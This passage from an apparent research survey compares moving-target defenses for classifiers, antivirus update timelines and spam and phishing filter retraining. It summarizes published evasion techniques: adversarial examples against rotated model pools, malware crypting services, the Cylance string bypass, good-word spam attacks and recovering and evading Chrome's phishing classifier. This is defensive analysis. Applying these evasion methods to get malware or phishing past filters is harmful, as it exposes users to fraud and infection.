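Song, Yan and Tan (2021) report in *DeepMTD* that making 20 forks, which are models trained from perturbed copies of a factory model, took about 45 minutes on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor. They trained on 34,799 pictures of German traffic signs. On CIFAR10 pictures, a fork needed 11 to 18 passes through the data, compared with 44 for a model trained from scratch.

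The main attack tested was Carlini and Wagner's (C&W), which looks for the smallest change that fools a model. Every example fooled the factory model, but only 7 to 17% fooled a new model trained from scratch. In an early test, 20 such models disagreed on about half of the altered pictures. When they all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time, so undetected attacks usually did no harm.

With 20 forks and fairly strong noise, the check caught 100% of the altered traffic signs, 84% of the altered CIFAR10 pictures and 90% of the altered handwritten digits. Using the majority answer without human help, the system correctly labeled up to 98% of the altered signs and CIFAR10 pictures. It did worse on the digits, where the attack had made larger changes.

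Requiring 20 models to agree is a strict test, and more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR10 pictures raised a false alarm. On traffic signs, a setting with 4% false alarms gave nearly perfect results, provided that the driver correctly labeled every flagged sign. Song and colleagues calculate that the driver would be asked about one ordinary sign in 25. Few drivers would tolerate that for long, and a self-driving car has no driver to ask.

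The computation needed to run 20 models is easier to reduce. The system can start with three randomly chosen forks and add more only if they disagree. Even when all the forks had to agree, three were enough for 93.6% of ordinary inputs. Altered inputs needed 13.4 forks on average. At a 4% false-alarm rate, stopping early reduced protection by about two percentage points.

### An attacker who makes forks too

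The 2021 paper also tests an attacker who has the factory model, the training data and the method. This attacker makes 20 forks of their own and looks for changes that fool them together. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded:

| Attack built on | Tested on | Digits | CIFAR10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory model | One new model | 7% | 17% | 7% |
| Attacker's 20 forks | The same 20 forks | 50% | 57% | 52% |
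| Attacker's 20 forks | One new model | 38% | 52% | 51% |

On traffic signs, the attack did almost as well on a model the attacker had never seen as on the forks used to build the attack. This fits what Nasr and colleagues found with Magika, where an attacker with many substitute models regained most of the success lost to a new seed. Keeping the new model secret protects it only from attackers who don't build similar models.

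The disagreement check protected the system better than secrecy did. With 20 forks and the same noise as before, it caught 94 of 100 new attacks on traffic signs. But the forks mislabeled five of the six it missed, whereas in the earlier attack they had correctly labeled every picture that slipped past the check. With the check loosened to reduce false alarms to about 2%, the system withstood 98.9% of attacks built on the factory model but only 72% of those built on the attacker's forks.

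Training the victim's models from scratch raised the second figure to 99%, with 4% false alarms. The forks seem to have been too similar, which is consistent with evidence that fine-tuned models inherit the weaknesses of the model they came from. Training from scratch can take up to four times as long, although it might be feasible while a car is parked overnight.

Another attacker has only the training data and uses it to compute a single pattern to add to any sign. The pattern fooled the factory model 38% of the time and a new model 37% of the time, so changing models made almost no difference. The full system withstood 84% of these attacks with 5% false alarms, and 95% with 11% false alarms. A pattern that works on many signs is more convenient for someone printing stickers than one computed separately for each photograph.

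All the C&W attacks used the setting that changes images least and moves them just past the classifier's decision boundary. Song and colleagues chose it because people are less likely to notice the change, and they show that attacks that make larger changes transfer more often. The 7 to 17% in the table is therefore close to the best case for the defender.

### A new set of models for every video frame

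Song, Yan and colleagues (2022) write in *Sardino* that the earlier design's 45 minutes of retraining could drain the battery of a parked gasoline car, that its training data takes up space, and that its models stay in place long enough for someone to steal them. Sardino replaces retraining with a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into the weights of a complete classifier. Generating a classifier takes about 0.1 milliseconds on the same computer, so a car can use a new set of classifiers for every frame of video.

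The generator h takes a random input z and produces weights θ = h(z). Its training reduces

L(y, f_θ(x)) + exp(−Var(θ))

One term in the generator's training objective rewards accurate classifiers, and another rewards differences between their weights. At the same time, a second network learns to alter images to fool the generated classifiers, and the generator learns to produce classifiers that resist these changes. In a test of 100,000 generated classifiers, accuracy on traffic signs ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained classifier.

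Sardino also runs several classifiers on each picture and refers it to a person if they disagree. The table shows attacks built on a substitute that the attacker trained on the same data, at a false-alarm rate of about 2%:

| Attack | Fooled the substitute | Fooled Sardino |
|---|---|---|
| One-step change to every pixel | 97.4% | 3.7% |
| C&W | 100% | 2.5% |
| One pattern for all pictures | 45% | 8.5% |
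| Printed-style patch | 33.1% | 11.8% |

Of the four attacks, the patch was the weakest on the substitute and the strongest on Sardino. If both columns count all the test pictures, more than a third of the patch's effect carried over to Sardino, compared with a fortieth of C&W's. A patch is also the easiest of the four to put on a real sign. Song and colleagues drove the system around Singapore to test its speed but did not try attacks on the road. They argue that their laboratory attacks were a harder test because they could alter individual pixels.

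These percentages don't show that renewing the models for every frame gives the attacker more chances, since a camera sees the same sign in many frames and each one meets a new set of models. If the patch had an independent 11.8% chance in each frame, it would succeed at least once in ten frames about 71% of the time. The real figure would be lower because frames resemble one another, and a car that waits for several frames to agree would ignore a single mistake. But a sticker can't change once it is up, so it isn't obvious that new models every frame are much better against it than new models every night.

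Song and colleagues also tested Sardino against an attacker who had the exact set of models in use. The attack got past the check 52% of the time when the false alarm rate was 1.1%, and 37% of the time when it was 5.2%. Sardino did much better against an attacker who had only the generator and used it to make a substitute set, though they show this in a chart without exact figures. Nasr and colleagues' attacker used up to 4,096 substitutes against Magika, and a stolen generator could produce that many classifiers in under a second.

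### Morphence, a pool that expires

Morphence uses a pool of ten models and replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries, 1,000 in the experiments. To make each model, it copies one original model and adds noise to the weights, as Song and colleagues' cars do, then retrains the copy on a differently shifted or rotated version of the data. Some copies also get adversarial training. For each input, Morphence runs all ten models and returns the answer of the most confident one. It prepares the next pool before discarding the current one.

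The query budget Q can't be as small as the defender likes, because making a pool takes time. If a pool takes T seconds to make, each query takes t seconds and K pools are in reserve, Amich and Eshete set the budget at

Q = T ÷ (K·t)

As an invented example, suppose a pool takes an hour to make, a query takes 10 milliseconds and five pools are waiting. Then Q is 72,000. At that rate, the service uses up all five pools while making one new one, so the reserve shrinks and Q has to rise. In the long run, a busy service needs Q = T ÷ t, or 360,000 queries, unless it makes several pools at once. An attacker could learn a good deal in that time.

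Amich and Eshete tested whether old attacks still work after a defense renews its pool of models. They built adversarial examples by repeatedly querying the first pool, then sent them unchanged to the next four. About 87% of the examples that had worked on handwritten digits stopped working, compared with only 21% on CIFAR10. Some of the roughly 79% that still worked on CIFAR10 may be ordinary mistakes, since the original model got about 16% of unaltered pictures wrong. This experiment is the closest the moving-target literature comes to a survival curve over several renewals, but the 79% is an average and doesn't show whether the same examples survived every time.

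The CIFAR10 result is probably the better guide to real products, since classifying handwritten digits is unusually easy. Retraining the copies on different versions of the data helped only a little, reducing the share of one-step attack examples that transferred between models in a CIFAR10 pool from 95% to 86%. Adversarially training some of the models reduced transfer further, but transfer rose again when all of them were trained this way, presumably because they had become more alike.

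### Why Morphence failed against a stronger attack

In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) tested the original Morphence against PGD, an attack the first paper omitted. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 with nine of the pool's ten models adversarially trained. The attacker computed the C&W, one-step and PGD attacks on the original model and never saw the pool's weights.

| Attack | No defense | One adversarially trained model | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
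|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| C&W | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| One-step | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 52.0% |
| Repeated queries | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 75.1% |

Under the PGD attack, Morphence was no more accurate than the undefended model or random guessing among ten classes. C&W makes the smallest change that fools a model, and that change fails on a slightly different model. PGD keeps altering the input to increase the model's error, up to a limit on how much each pixel can change. The limit here was large, at 0.3 of each pixel's full range, almost five times the limit Awad and colleagues used.

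Morphence's rule for choosing a model weakened the defense further. It uses the most confident model's prediction, and an adversarial example often makes a vulnerable model very confident in its wrong answer. Almost all the PGD images went to models without adversarial training, though only one model in ten lacked it in this setup.

Morphence-2.0 adds a detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data. The detector sends inputs beyond a threshold to the adversarially trained models and the rest to the ordinary ones. With the threshold used in the table, which is the distance that 90% of a set of ordinary pictures stay within, every PGD picture went to an adversarially trained model. Raising the threshold to 95% brought accuracy on unaltered pictures back to 83.3%, but only 44% of the PGD pictures then went to the adversarially trained models, and accuracy under PGD fell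 to 28.2%.

The repair works against the attack that broke Morphence. But Amich and colleagues still computed their white-box attacks on the original model alone, so the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that fool the ordinary model while keeping the input close to the training data. Renewing the pool wouldn't prevent this, since the design doesn't renew the detector.

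The comparison with adversarial training is also less favorable to Morphence than it looks. C&W examples transfer poorly, so the adversarially trained model's 1.3% accuracy under C&W suggests that the attacker used that model's own weights. Morphence faced examples made on the model its pool was derived from. An attacker with the current pool's weights would presumably do much better against Morphence.

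### Small models for edge devices

Several other designs, including MTDeep (2019) and EI-MTD (2020), keep a fixed set of models and change which one answers. MTDeep's models have different architectures. EI-MTD is meant for devices with little computing power. A large model in the cloud trains several small ones to imitate it while making them differ from one another, and the device switches between them.

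Both designs choose the model with a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to probabilities for using each model and the attacker responds as well as possible. The defender doesn't know whether a given user is an attacker and has to weigh accuracy for ordinary users against losses to attackers.

The benefit depends on how much attacks transfer. Suppose that a device picks evenly among n models, and that an attack always fools the model it was built on and fools each of the others with probability t. It then succeeds with probability

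(1 + (n − 1)·t) ÷ n

If a defender picks one of ten models at random for each input, an adversarial example that fools one of them has a 28% chance of fooling the model picked if it transfers to each other model with probability 0.2, and an 82% chance if that probability is 0.8. Song and colleagues call picking from a fixed set a weak form of moving-target defense, since a set of three to six known models is small enough for an attacker to fool all of them at once.

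According to Amich and Eshete, EI-MTD also loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs in exchange for robustness, because adversarial training makes its large model less accurate and the small models inherit that loss. To avoid this, Morphence adversarially trains only some of its models, which left it with the weak model that PGD exploited.

### What a different model on every device changes

Per-device models make extraction less useful to an outside attacker, who gets only one of the models and still has to rely on transfer to attack anyone else's. Unlike Sitatapatra's keys, they don't require the manufacturer to train every model, because the customers' devices do the training.

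How much per-device models help depends on what the attacker needs. A scammer who reaches 100,000 people doesn't mind if an attack works on only half of their devices, but someone trying to fool one particular car needs it to work on that car. The attacker who made 20 forks fooled a single unseen model about half the time on traffic signs, so without the disagreement check, per-device models would roughly halve the scammer's audience.

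Making models on the device also requires having the training data there, or a generator already trained on it. That is reasonable for about 35,000 small pictures of road signs, which rarely change. But Magika was trained on 24 million files, and a phishing detector needs examples of this month's scams, which the device doesn't have until the vendor sends an update. Song and colleagues suggest making new forks after each factory release. The on-device models then add variety between updates but don't replace them.

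Vendors also can't test exactly what their customers run. Sardino could check each new set of classifiers on stored pictures before using it, but checking 100 classifiers takes about 7 seconds, which is too slow to do for every frame. To let engineers investigate an accident later, the car can save the random numbers it used, which takes up 5.5 megabytes an hour.

### The attacker these tests leave out

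The table shows what attackers had in the main tests and the worst result reported in each design's own paper. It leaves out the tests in which Song and colleagues gave the attacker the exact models under attack.

| Design | The attacker had | The attacker lacked | Worst reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Factory model, training data and method | The victim's forks | 28% of attacks succeeded at 2% false alarms |
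| Sardino | Training data, or the generator | The models in use | 11.8% of patches succeeded |
| Morphence | Original model, or answers to queries | The pool's weights | 10.1% accuracy under PGD |
| Morphence-2.0 | Original model, or answers to queries | The pool's weights and an attack on the detector | 28.2% accuracy under PGD |

None of these studies tests an attacker who extracts the new models after each renewal. Song and colleagues exclude such an attacker on purpose, arguing that someone who can read a car's memory should take over the car instead of using stickers. That argument is sensible when the victim owns the device, but it doesn't apply when the attacker owns it.

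That attacker has the current models by definition. The closest figures are the 50 to 57% success rates against 20 forks that the attacker held and Sardino's 37 to 52%. The attack on the 20 forks looked for the smallest change that would push them all toward the same wrong answer, so an attacker willing to make larger changes might do better. The owner could also stop the renewals or hold the random numbers constant, then attack the same set of models for as long as they like.

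A test of the missing case would have the attacker start extracting the new models and building a new attack at each renewal, and would record how long this takes and how often the attack works. The time matters as much as the success rate, because a pool used for one night is useful if rebuilding the attack takes a week but nearly useless if a script can do it in ten minutes.

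## How do antivirus products update, and how long are users exposed first?

Antivirus vendors release new detection rules anywhere from every two hours to once a week, yet new malware can still get past some products for weeks. Vendors have used frequent updates against attackers for decades, so their experience is relevant to model rotation, although these updates mostly replace lists of patterns that match known malware. Their trained models seem to change much less often.

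### Signatures, heuristics and models

A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware. The simplest is a file's hash, a short code computed from the whole file that changes completely if a single byte changes. Other signatures look for particular strings or sequences of bytes, and can match a whole family of related files. Analysts often write these in YARA, a language in which each rule lists strings and the combination that counts as a match. Heuristics are rules about suspicious traits or behavior, so they can flag a file that nobody has seen before. A machine-learning model can too, using weights learned from many labeled files.

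VirusTotal scans each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus products, including products of all these kinds. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatures match known threats, while heuristics and machine learning try to catch new malware and malware that has changed enough to no longer match its signatures.

A vendor can ship new signatures as a data file without changing the program that reads them. Microsoft updates the "security intelligence" in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, several times a day, according to *Manage Microsoft Defender Antivirus Updates using Intune*, a guide for administrators. Security intelligence covers signatures and other detection logic. Microsoft updates the scanning engine and the rest of the program monthly. Defender also consults Microsoft's cloud when the computer is online.

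Apple updates the YARA rules in XProtect, the malware scanner in macOS, separately from the operating system. XProtect checks an app when it first launches, when its files change and when new rules arrive. New rules came every two weeks in February 2025, according to *Last Week on My Mac* (2025), an article on The Eclectic Light Company's blog about Macs, and weekly by September, according to the same blog's *Security data updates in Sequoia and Tahoe* (2025). macOS also has rules that look for suspicious behavior, but Apple uses those mainly to gather intelligence for its security team, as *What to expect of XProtects?* (2025) explains.

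When someone installs an Android app from outside Google's store, Google Play Protect compares the app with known malware and runs a machine-learned model on the phone, according to Google's *On-device protections*. For unfamiliar apps, it can send information about the code to Google's servers for closer analysis, SecurityWeek has reported. Google says this real-time scanning found more than 27 million new malicious apps in 2025. The company doesn't appear to publish how often it replaces the model on the phone.

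The fastest published schedule comes from Antiy, a Chinese security company that supplies an antivirus engine to other firms. In the first week of July 2023, Antiy released 84 updates to its virus database, or 12 a day (Antiy, 2023). These updates added 63,160 detection rules covering 10,755 new malware variants.

These schedules don't show how often vendors retrain their models, since a vendor can put new weights in the same package as new signatures or keep the model on its own servers. In July 2019, seven years after Cylance was founded, BlackBerry said the product was on its sixth generation of models. That is roughly one generation a year, although each may have included several retrained versions.

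### Four delays before protection

The zero-hour window is the time between a new threat's first appearance and protection against it on the user's device. It is the sum of four delays:

W = S + A + R + D

S is the time until the vendor first gets a copy of the threat. A is the time the vendor then takes to analyze it and write a rule or retrain a model. R is the wait for the next release, and D is the time that release takes to reach users.

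S is the hardest to measure. Researchers usually date malware by its first submission to VirusTotal, but attackers may have been using it long before. *Trouble With Time* (2026), a study of malware dates, cites evidence that some files reach VirusTotal within hours of appearing on a device, and that antivirus vendors may see others 100 days before VirusTotal does. Nobody seems to have measured how long malware circulates before it reaches a device that a vendor or researcher monitors. Most published measurements of the zero-hour window therefore start too late.

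The evidence on A is also indirect. *AndroTruth* (2025) describes a collection of Android malware taken from experts' public reports. Only 10.74% of the samples appeared in a report within 30 days of reaching VirusTotal, and 28.34% took more than a year. Vendors can protect customers long before they publish anything, so these figures measure the delay in public reporting, not protection. For a classifier, A may also include a training run.

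Defenders who rely on freely shared signatures can wait much longer. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026), in *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public GitHub repositories. The typical delay between a rule's first appearance and its adoption in another repository was 4.2 years, and the typical repository had been inactive for 782 days.

R depends on the release schedule. If a rule becomes ready at a random time and the vendor releases updates every T days, the rule waits T/2 days on average. The table applies this formula to the published schedules.

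| Product | What changes | Time between releases | Average wait for the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiy's engine, July 2023 | Virus database | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Apple XProtect, September 2025 | YARA rules | 1 week | 3.5 days |
| Apple XProtect, February 2025 | YARA rules | 2 weeks | 7 days |
| Microsoft Defender | Scanning engine | 1 month | About 15 days |

Vendors can release urgent updates early, so the averages may be lower. Moving from weekly to daily releases shortens the average wait for an update by about three days. This matters a lot if the vendor finishes its analysis in an hour, but very little if the malware circulated for 100 days before the vendor saw it.

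### How long malware goes undetected

*Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024) tracked VirusTotal's daily results for 1,500 new malware samples over 90 days. Security researchers had shared the samples on MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, between November 10 and 17, 2023. On the first day, about 64% of VirusTotal's scanning engines flagged the average sample. The figure rose to almost 69% within 30 days and then stayed flat.

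The study began on November 21, at least four days after the samples were submitted. It therefore missed the first hours, when frequent updates should help most, and some engines could probably already detect the samples. From then on, a month of updates raised the average detection rate by only about five percentage points, or roughly four more engines out of 79. After three months, almost a third of the engines still missed the average sample.

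The choice of product mattered more than the month's wait. Haq and colleagues looked at the 20 most common malware families in a larger set of 635,000 samples. Nine of the 87 engines detected more than 95% of these samples on average, while the median engine detected 72%. Some families, such as sLoad, were difficult for most engines. On average, only 39% of engines detected sLoad samples, although the collection contained 21,000 of them. More frequent updates won't help much if a vendor's analysts or models keep missing the same family.

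These percentages probably understate how well the products work on a customer's computer. The engines that vendors supply to VirusTotal differ from their desktop products, and Haq and colleagues cite a small comparison in which the desktop versions detected more.

Joyce and colleagues looked for malware that every product missed at first. Each day from September 2023 to December 2024, they identified files new to VirusTotal and retrieved their first scan results within 24 hours. They found 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that at least five unrelated products flagged as malicious in a scan 30 or more days later. They compared only an early scan with a late one, so a file may have gone undetected for two days or several months. The count also excludes malware that every product still missed at the later scan, because the dataset labels those files harmless.

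Joyce and colleagues also trained a detection model on files from the first year. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 94.48% of malware in the test set but did substantially worse on the 6,315 evasive files (*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, 2026). Many of those files came from the same months as the training data, so their age doesn't fully explain why the model missed them, and training a newer model on similar data might not have helped much.

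*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked daily verdicts from 65 engines on 14,423 Windows files for more than a year. The files were all new to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018. The engines changed their verdicts about 2.57 million times. In 67% of these cases, the vendor had updated the engine since the previous scan, which suggests that updates cause most changes.

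But more than half of the changes were brief, with the engine soon returning to its earlier verdict. Another 15% happened without an update, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. About 3% probably came from VirusTotal running old and new copies of an engine side by side while an update spread.

On the first day, about half of the files had no detections from any engine. Within the year, at least one engine flagged 81% of these, or about 27% if brief reversals are left out. Some of the flagged files were probably harmless, so 27% isn't the share of malware that the engines had missed. The gap between 81% and 27% shows that a single new detection is weak evidence that an update has closed the zero-hour window.

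Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and SE Labs run regular real-world tests. *TOP3 2020*, a vendor's summary, lists these along with tests on fixed collections of files. The laboratories also count false alarms, which matters because a vendor could shorten its zero-hour window by flagging almost everything. A test score gives the share of threats that a product stopped, but not how long the vendor took to stop the rest.

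Malicious websites may go undetected for longer than malicious files. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a system that detected newly registered malicious domains an average of 3 days and 17 hours after they first appeared in internet address records. VirusTotal took more than eight days, probably because it checks an address only after somebody submits it.

### Repackaging and testing before release

Malware authors respond to frequent signature updates by repackaging the same program in a new file, which criminals call crypting. Crypting software encrypts or scrambles the malware and adds code that restores it when it runs. The new file has a different hash and may no longer contain the strings that a signature matches.

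Zhu and colleagues ran four existing ransomware programs through two commercial obfuscation tools to produce 120 files that were new to VirusTotal, and checked by hand that each still worked. They also obfuscated two harmless programs, because legitimate developers obfuscate their software to protect it from copying. Several engines raised many false alarms on these. A vendor that treats obfuscation itself as suspicious will catch more repackaged malware, but it will also block some legitimate software.

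Malware authors can test a file against many antivirus products before releasing it. VirusTotal shares submitted files with antivirus vendors, so criminals instead use counter-antivirus services, which scan files without telling the vendors. On May 27, 2025, US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains and a server that offered this testing along with crypting, which makes malware harder for antivirus products to detect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites sold and linked the sites to ransomware groups.

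The Justice Department's announcement doesn't name the domains, but The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* lists them as AVCheck.net, Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz, and reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. Dutch police called AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind. The FBI connected Cryptor.biz to at least 37 other investigations.

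According to The Record, crypting services cost from $15 to $1,000, depending on how many times a customer wants to test their malware. Even $1,000 is small for someone sending a file to 100,000 people, because it comes to one cent per person.

There seems to be no public measurement of how long a repackaged file stays undetected. Criminals pay for repackaging, which suggests that the files stay undetected long enough to be worth the money. A criminal who expects most victims to open an attachment on the first day doesn't need the file to stay undetected for weeks.

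Attackers weaken rotation as well as signatures by testing their files before release. They test against the products that victims are running that day, so it doesn't matter that last month's file no longer works. An update helps once the vendor gets a copy of the new file, or if the update happens to change the verdict on a file the vendor has never seen. Play Protect's server check makes it harder to test in secret, because trying out a new app with the check turned on may send Google the information it needs to detect the app.

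### A bypass that lasts until the model changes

Attackers usually have to repackage each new file separately, but a single weakness in a model can let many files evade detection. The CERT Coordination Center reported that the text strings that fooled Cylance in 2019 disguised three common malware families, Dridex, Gh0stRAT and Zeus. The attacker didn't have to rewrite any of them. A signature for one altered file would not have stopped the next one, because the weakness was in the model.

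Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that Cylance claimed its product could detect malicious files two years before they were created. A model that works on new malware for that long needs fewer updates, which is useful on computers that are seldom online. But a bypass that nobody reported would also have kept working while the model stayed the same.

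Cylance patched the bypass quickly because the researchers had published it. If a criminal had found it first and kept it secret, the vendor would have had no reason to hurry. The zero-hour window could have lasted until customers reported enough infections for someone to notice a pattern, or until a routine release happened to change the model.

Scheduled rotation is meant to deal with this case. Suppose that an attacker finds a bypass at a random moment, that the vendor doesn't know about it, and that the vendor releases a new version every T days. If each new version has an independent chance q of breaking the bypass, the attack works for an average of

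T/2 + T·(1 − q)/q = T·(1/q − 1/2)

If every monthly release breaks the bypass, the bypass lasts about two weeks on average. If each release has only a one-in-four chance of breaking it, it lasts three and a half months. Weekly releases would cut that to three and a half weeks if the chance stayed the same, but a model retrained on one more week of data differs less from the last one, so the chance would probably be smaller. If the new versions all share the weakness, the bypass keeps working however often they are released.

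BlackBerry pointed out that the bypass affected only one component of the product, which also had controls on scripts and memory. The CERT Coordination Center recommended that vendors keep using signatures and other rules alongside machine learning. Adding text to the end of a file doesn't change the malicious code, so a signature for that code should still match. Crypting hides the code from the signature but may make a model more likely to flag the file. An attacker therefore has fewer ways to evade a signature and a model at once.

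The fix also had to reach products that other companies had built with Cylance's software. BD, a medical technology company, used it on workstations in some of its products. In its *Product Security Bulletin for CylancePROTECT® Bypass Vulnerability*, BD warned that its list of affected products was incomplete.

### Where antivirus updates differ from rotation

Attackers are in a similar position with antivirus products and rotated classifiers, since anyone can install an antivirus product and test files against it offline. The updates work differently, though. Antiy added 63,160 rules in a week, and a vendor can leave older rules in place to keep catching older malware. A new classifier replaces the old one completely, so it can miss files that its predecessor caught, as Ghiani and colleagues found with Android malware. A vendor can also check a new signature fairly quickly by confirming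 that it matches the intended malware and not common harmless programs. A new model may change the verdict on any file, so it needs more testing, and a faulty update released in a hurry can itself do harm.

A signature for a known file reliably blocks exact copies of it. Retraining doesn't guarantee this unless the vendor trains on the file or others like it, and even then an attacker can compute a new attack. Yang and colleagues' substitute models for antivirus products stayed accurate through months of updates, so frequent releases don't necessarily make a product much less predictable to someone who has studied it.

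Training data can also carry a blind spot from one version to the next. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file harmless if no product flagged it when VirusTotal scanned it again at least 30 days after its first submission. This rule is sensible for a dataset of more than three million files, which nobody could check by hand. But if malware evades every product for that long, a model trained on these labels learns to treat it as harmless. The problem is worse for a vendor that labels its training data with the verdicts of its own previous version, because an attacker then has to evade only one product. Weekly retraining on such labels would repeat the mistake until someone outside the process, such as an analyst or a victim, reports the file.

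## What have spam and phishing filters learned from constant retraining?

Two decades of experience with spam and phishing filters suggest that retraining quickly defeats a trick that many attackers reuse, but usually comes too late to stop the campaign that introduced it. Retraining also gives attackers some influence over the next version of the filter, because they produce part of the newest training data.

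Spam filters were among the first classifiers to face opponents who adapt. Researchers first applied naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, to spam in 1998. Once filters had learned that "Viagra" usually means spam, spammers wrote "vi@gra", and the filters had to learn that too. Frequent retraining suited email well because users report spam, which gives the provider fresh labeled examples. Naive Bayes also learns mostly by counting words, so training a new version takes little computation.

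### Good words

Spammers also learned to add words that are typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how well this works. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labeled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. Both filters give every word a weight, add up the weights in a message, and block it if the total passes a threshold. In the naive Bayes filter, the weight of a word is

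w = ln(P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate))

A word that is more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight, which makes it a "good word" for a spammer. The second filter, maximum entropy, chooses all its weights together to fit the labels as well as possible, and it missed 31% less spam than the first.

Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding good words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The table shows how many words this took and, in parentheses, how many test messages the attacker had to send.

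| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Never worked | Never worked |
| Common English words | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing the filter | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing the filter | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

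Adding random words to a message made it look more like spam to the filters. Spammers had already been padding their messages this way, and the filters had learned the pattern from their training data. Retraining had therefore defeated one version of padding.

An attacker who could test messages could fool the more accurate filter more easily, because it relied heavily on a few words and testing revealed which ones.

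### Retraining against good words

An invented example shows why retraining helps. Suppose a word appears in 1% of legitimate messages and 0.1% of spam. The filter gives it a weight of ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If spammers use the word until it appears in 2% of spam, the retrained filter gives it a weight of ln 2, or about +0.7, and the word counts against every message that contains it.

Lowd and Meek added words to spam, one at a time from a list of 1,000, until each message passed the filter or had 100 extra words. With the best lists, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 newer messages, in which they had altered the spam in the same way. The retrained filters blocked about as much altered spam as the original filters had blocked of ordinary spam.

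Lowd and Meek call frequent retraining "the only remedy we know of", but their experiment favored the defender. They tested only replayed attacks, adding words from lists made for the old filters rather than looking for new good words against the retrained ones. They also had correct labels for thousands of altered messages at once, and they used test data to decide how heavily to weight recent messages. They admit that the result depends on who is quicker, and "assume (and hope!)" that it will be the defender.

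### Classification as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to anticipate the spammer's next move instead of waiting for it. They treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and computed the classifier that does best if the adversary responds optimally. The filter has to account for both how likely a message is to be ordinary spam and which other spam messages a spammer could easily have changed into it.

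Suppose a pattern of words normally occurs in 90 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. An ordinary filter estimates a 10% chance of spam and lets messages with that pattern through. But if spammers could easily give another 200 spam messages the same pattern, and would benefit from doing so, the chance rises to 210 in 300, or 70%. In experiments on spam, Dalvi and colleagues found that a filter that accounts for such changes greatly outperformed one trained in the usual way.

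Lowd and Meek objected that the method assumes a spammer who knows the filter completely and acts optimally, yet doesn't know that the filter has adjusted. On a phone or PC, attackers can extract the classifier, so the first assumption is nearly true. But the classifier they extract is the adjusted version, so the assumption that they don't know about the adjustment fails.

### The phishing filter inside Chrome

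Lowd and Meek's attacker had to guess or send test messages. Liang, Su and colleagues showed in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016) how much easier evasion is when the filter ships with the product. They studied the phishing classifier in Chrome, which then had more than a billion users. The classifier combined 2,130 weighted rules about a page's address, structure and words. If the score was below 0.5, Chrome treated the page as legitimate without checking with Google's servers.

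Google had replaced each word or address in the rules with a hash to hide it. This gives weak protection, because anyone can hash likely words and look for matches. After roughly a day of computing, Liang and colleagues had fully recovered 84.8% of the rules and part of another 9.2%. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, all of which passed the filter in the current version of Chrome. Either adding features that the filter associated with legitimate pages or removing suspicious ones was enough. When they added features of the page's structure, they needed an average of 2.2 per page. Six additions to the text of a copied bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784.

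Liang and colleagues report receiving no response from Google. They considered closing the source code and making the program harder to read, but concluded that either would only slow an attacker down.

Google later changed the system. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Chrome began downloading its decision threshold in September 2020 instead of using a fixed 0.5. When they reported weaknesses to Google in February 2021, the Chrome team agreed with the findings and said it was working on improvements. By 2023, Google had added the classifier that looks at a page's appearance.

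Some of the 2016 researchers then tested the new system in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). Miao, Feng and colleagues found that the 2016 technique still fooled the older classifier, even though Google had replaced that model several times in between. The technique therefore kept working across versions, although individual altered pages may not have.

The image classifier did no better. Miao and colleagues collected 135 phishing pages that it caught and altered them so that all of them got past it. This took an average of 10.7 minutes per page on a PC, without using a graphics card. In a test, 23 computer science students spotted the changes on 34% of the altered pages and wrongly reported changes on 33% of the originals.

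Miao and colleagues also retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, and it caught all of the other 85. They conclude that Google shouldn't keep the same weights for long. But the 85 pages targeted the old weights, so this is another replay test, like the one by Thakur and colleagues, and doesn't show that 10.7 minutes of work on the new weights would fail. Miao and colleagues also don't report how many ordinary pages the retrained model blocked.

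Retraining a classifier can't fix failures elsewhere in the system. When Pourmohamad and colleagues visited 300 phishing sites in May 2020, Chrome never ran its classifier on 34% of them, often because the model had failed to load. In April 2023, Google added none of their 70 test sites without a login form to its blocklist.

### How Chrome's models change now

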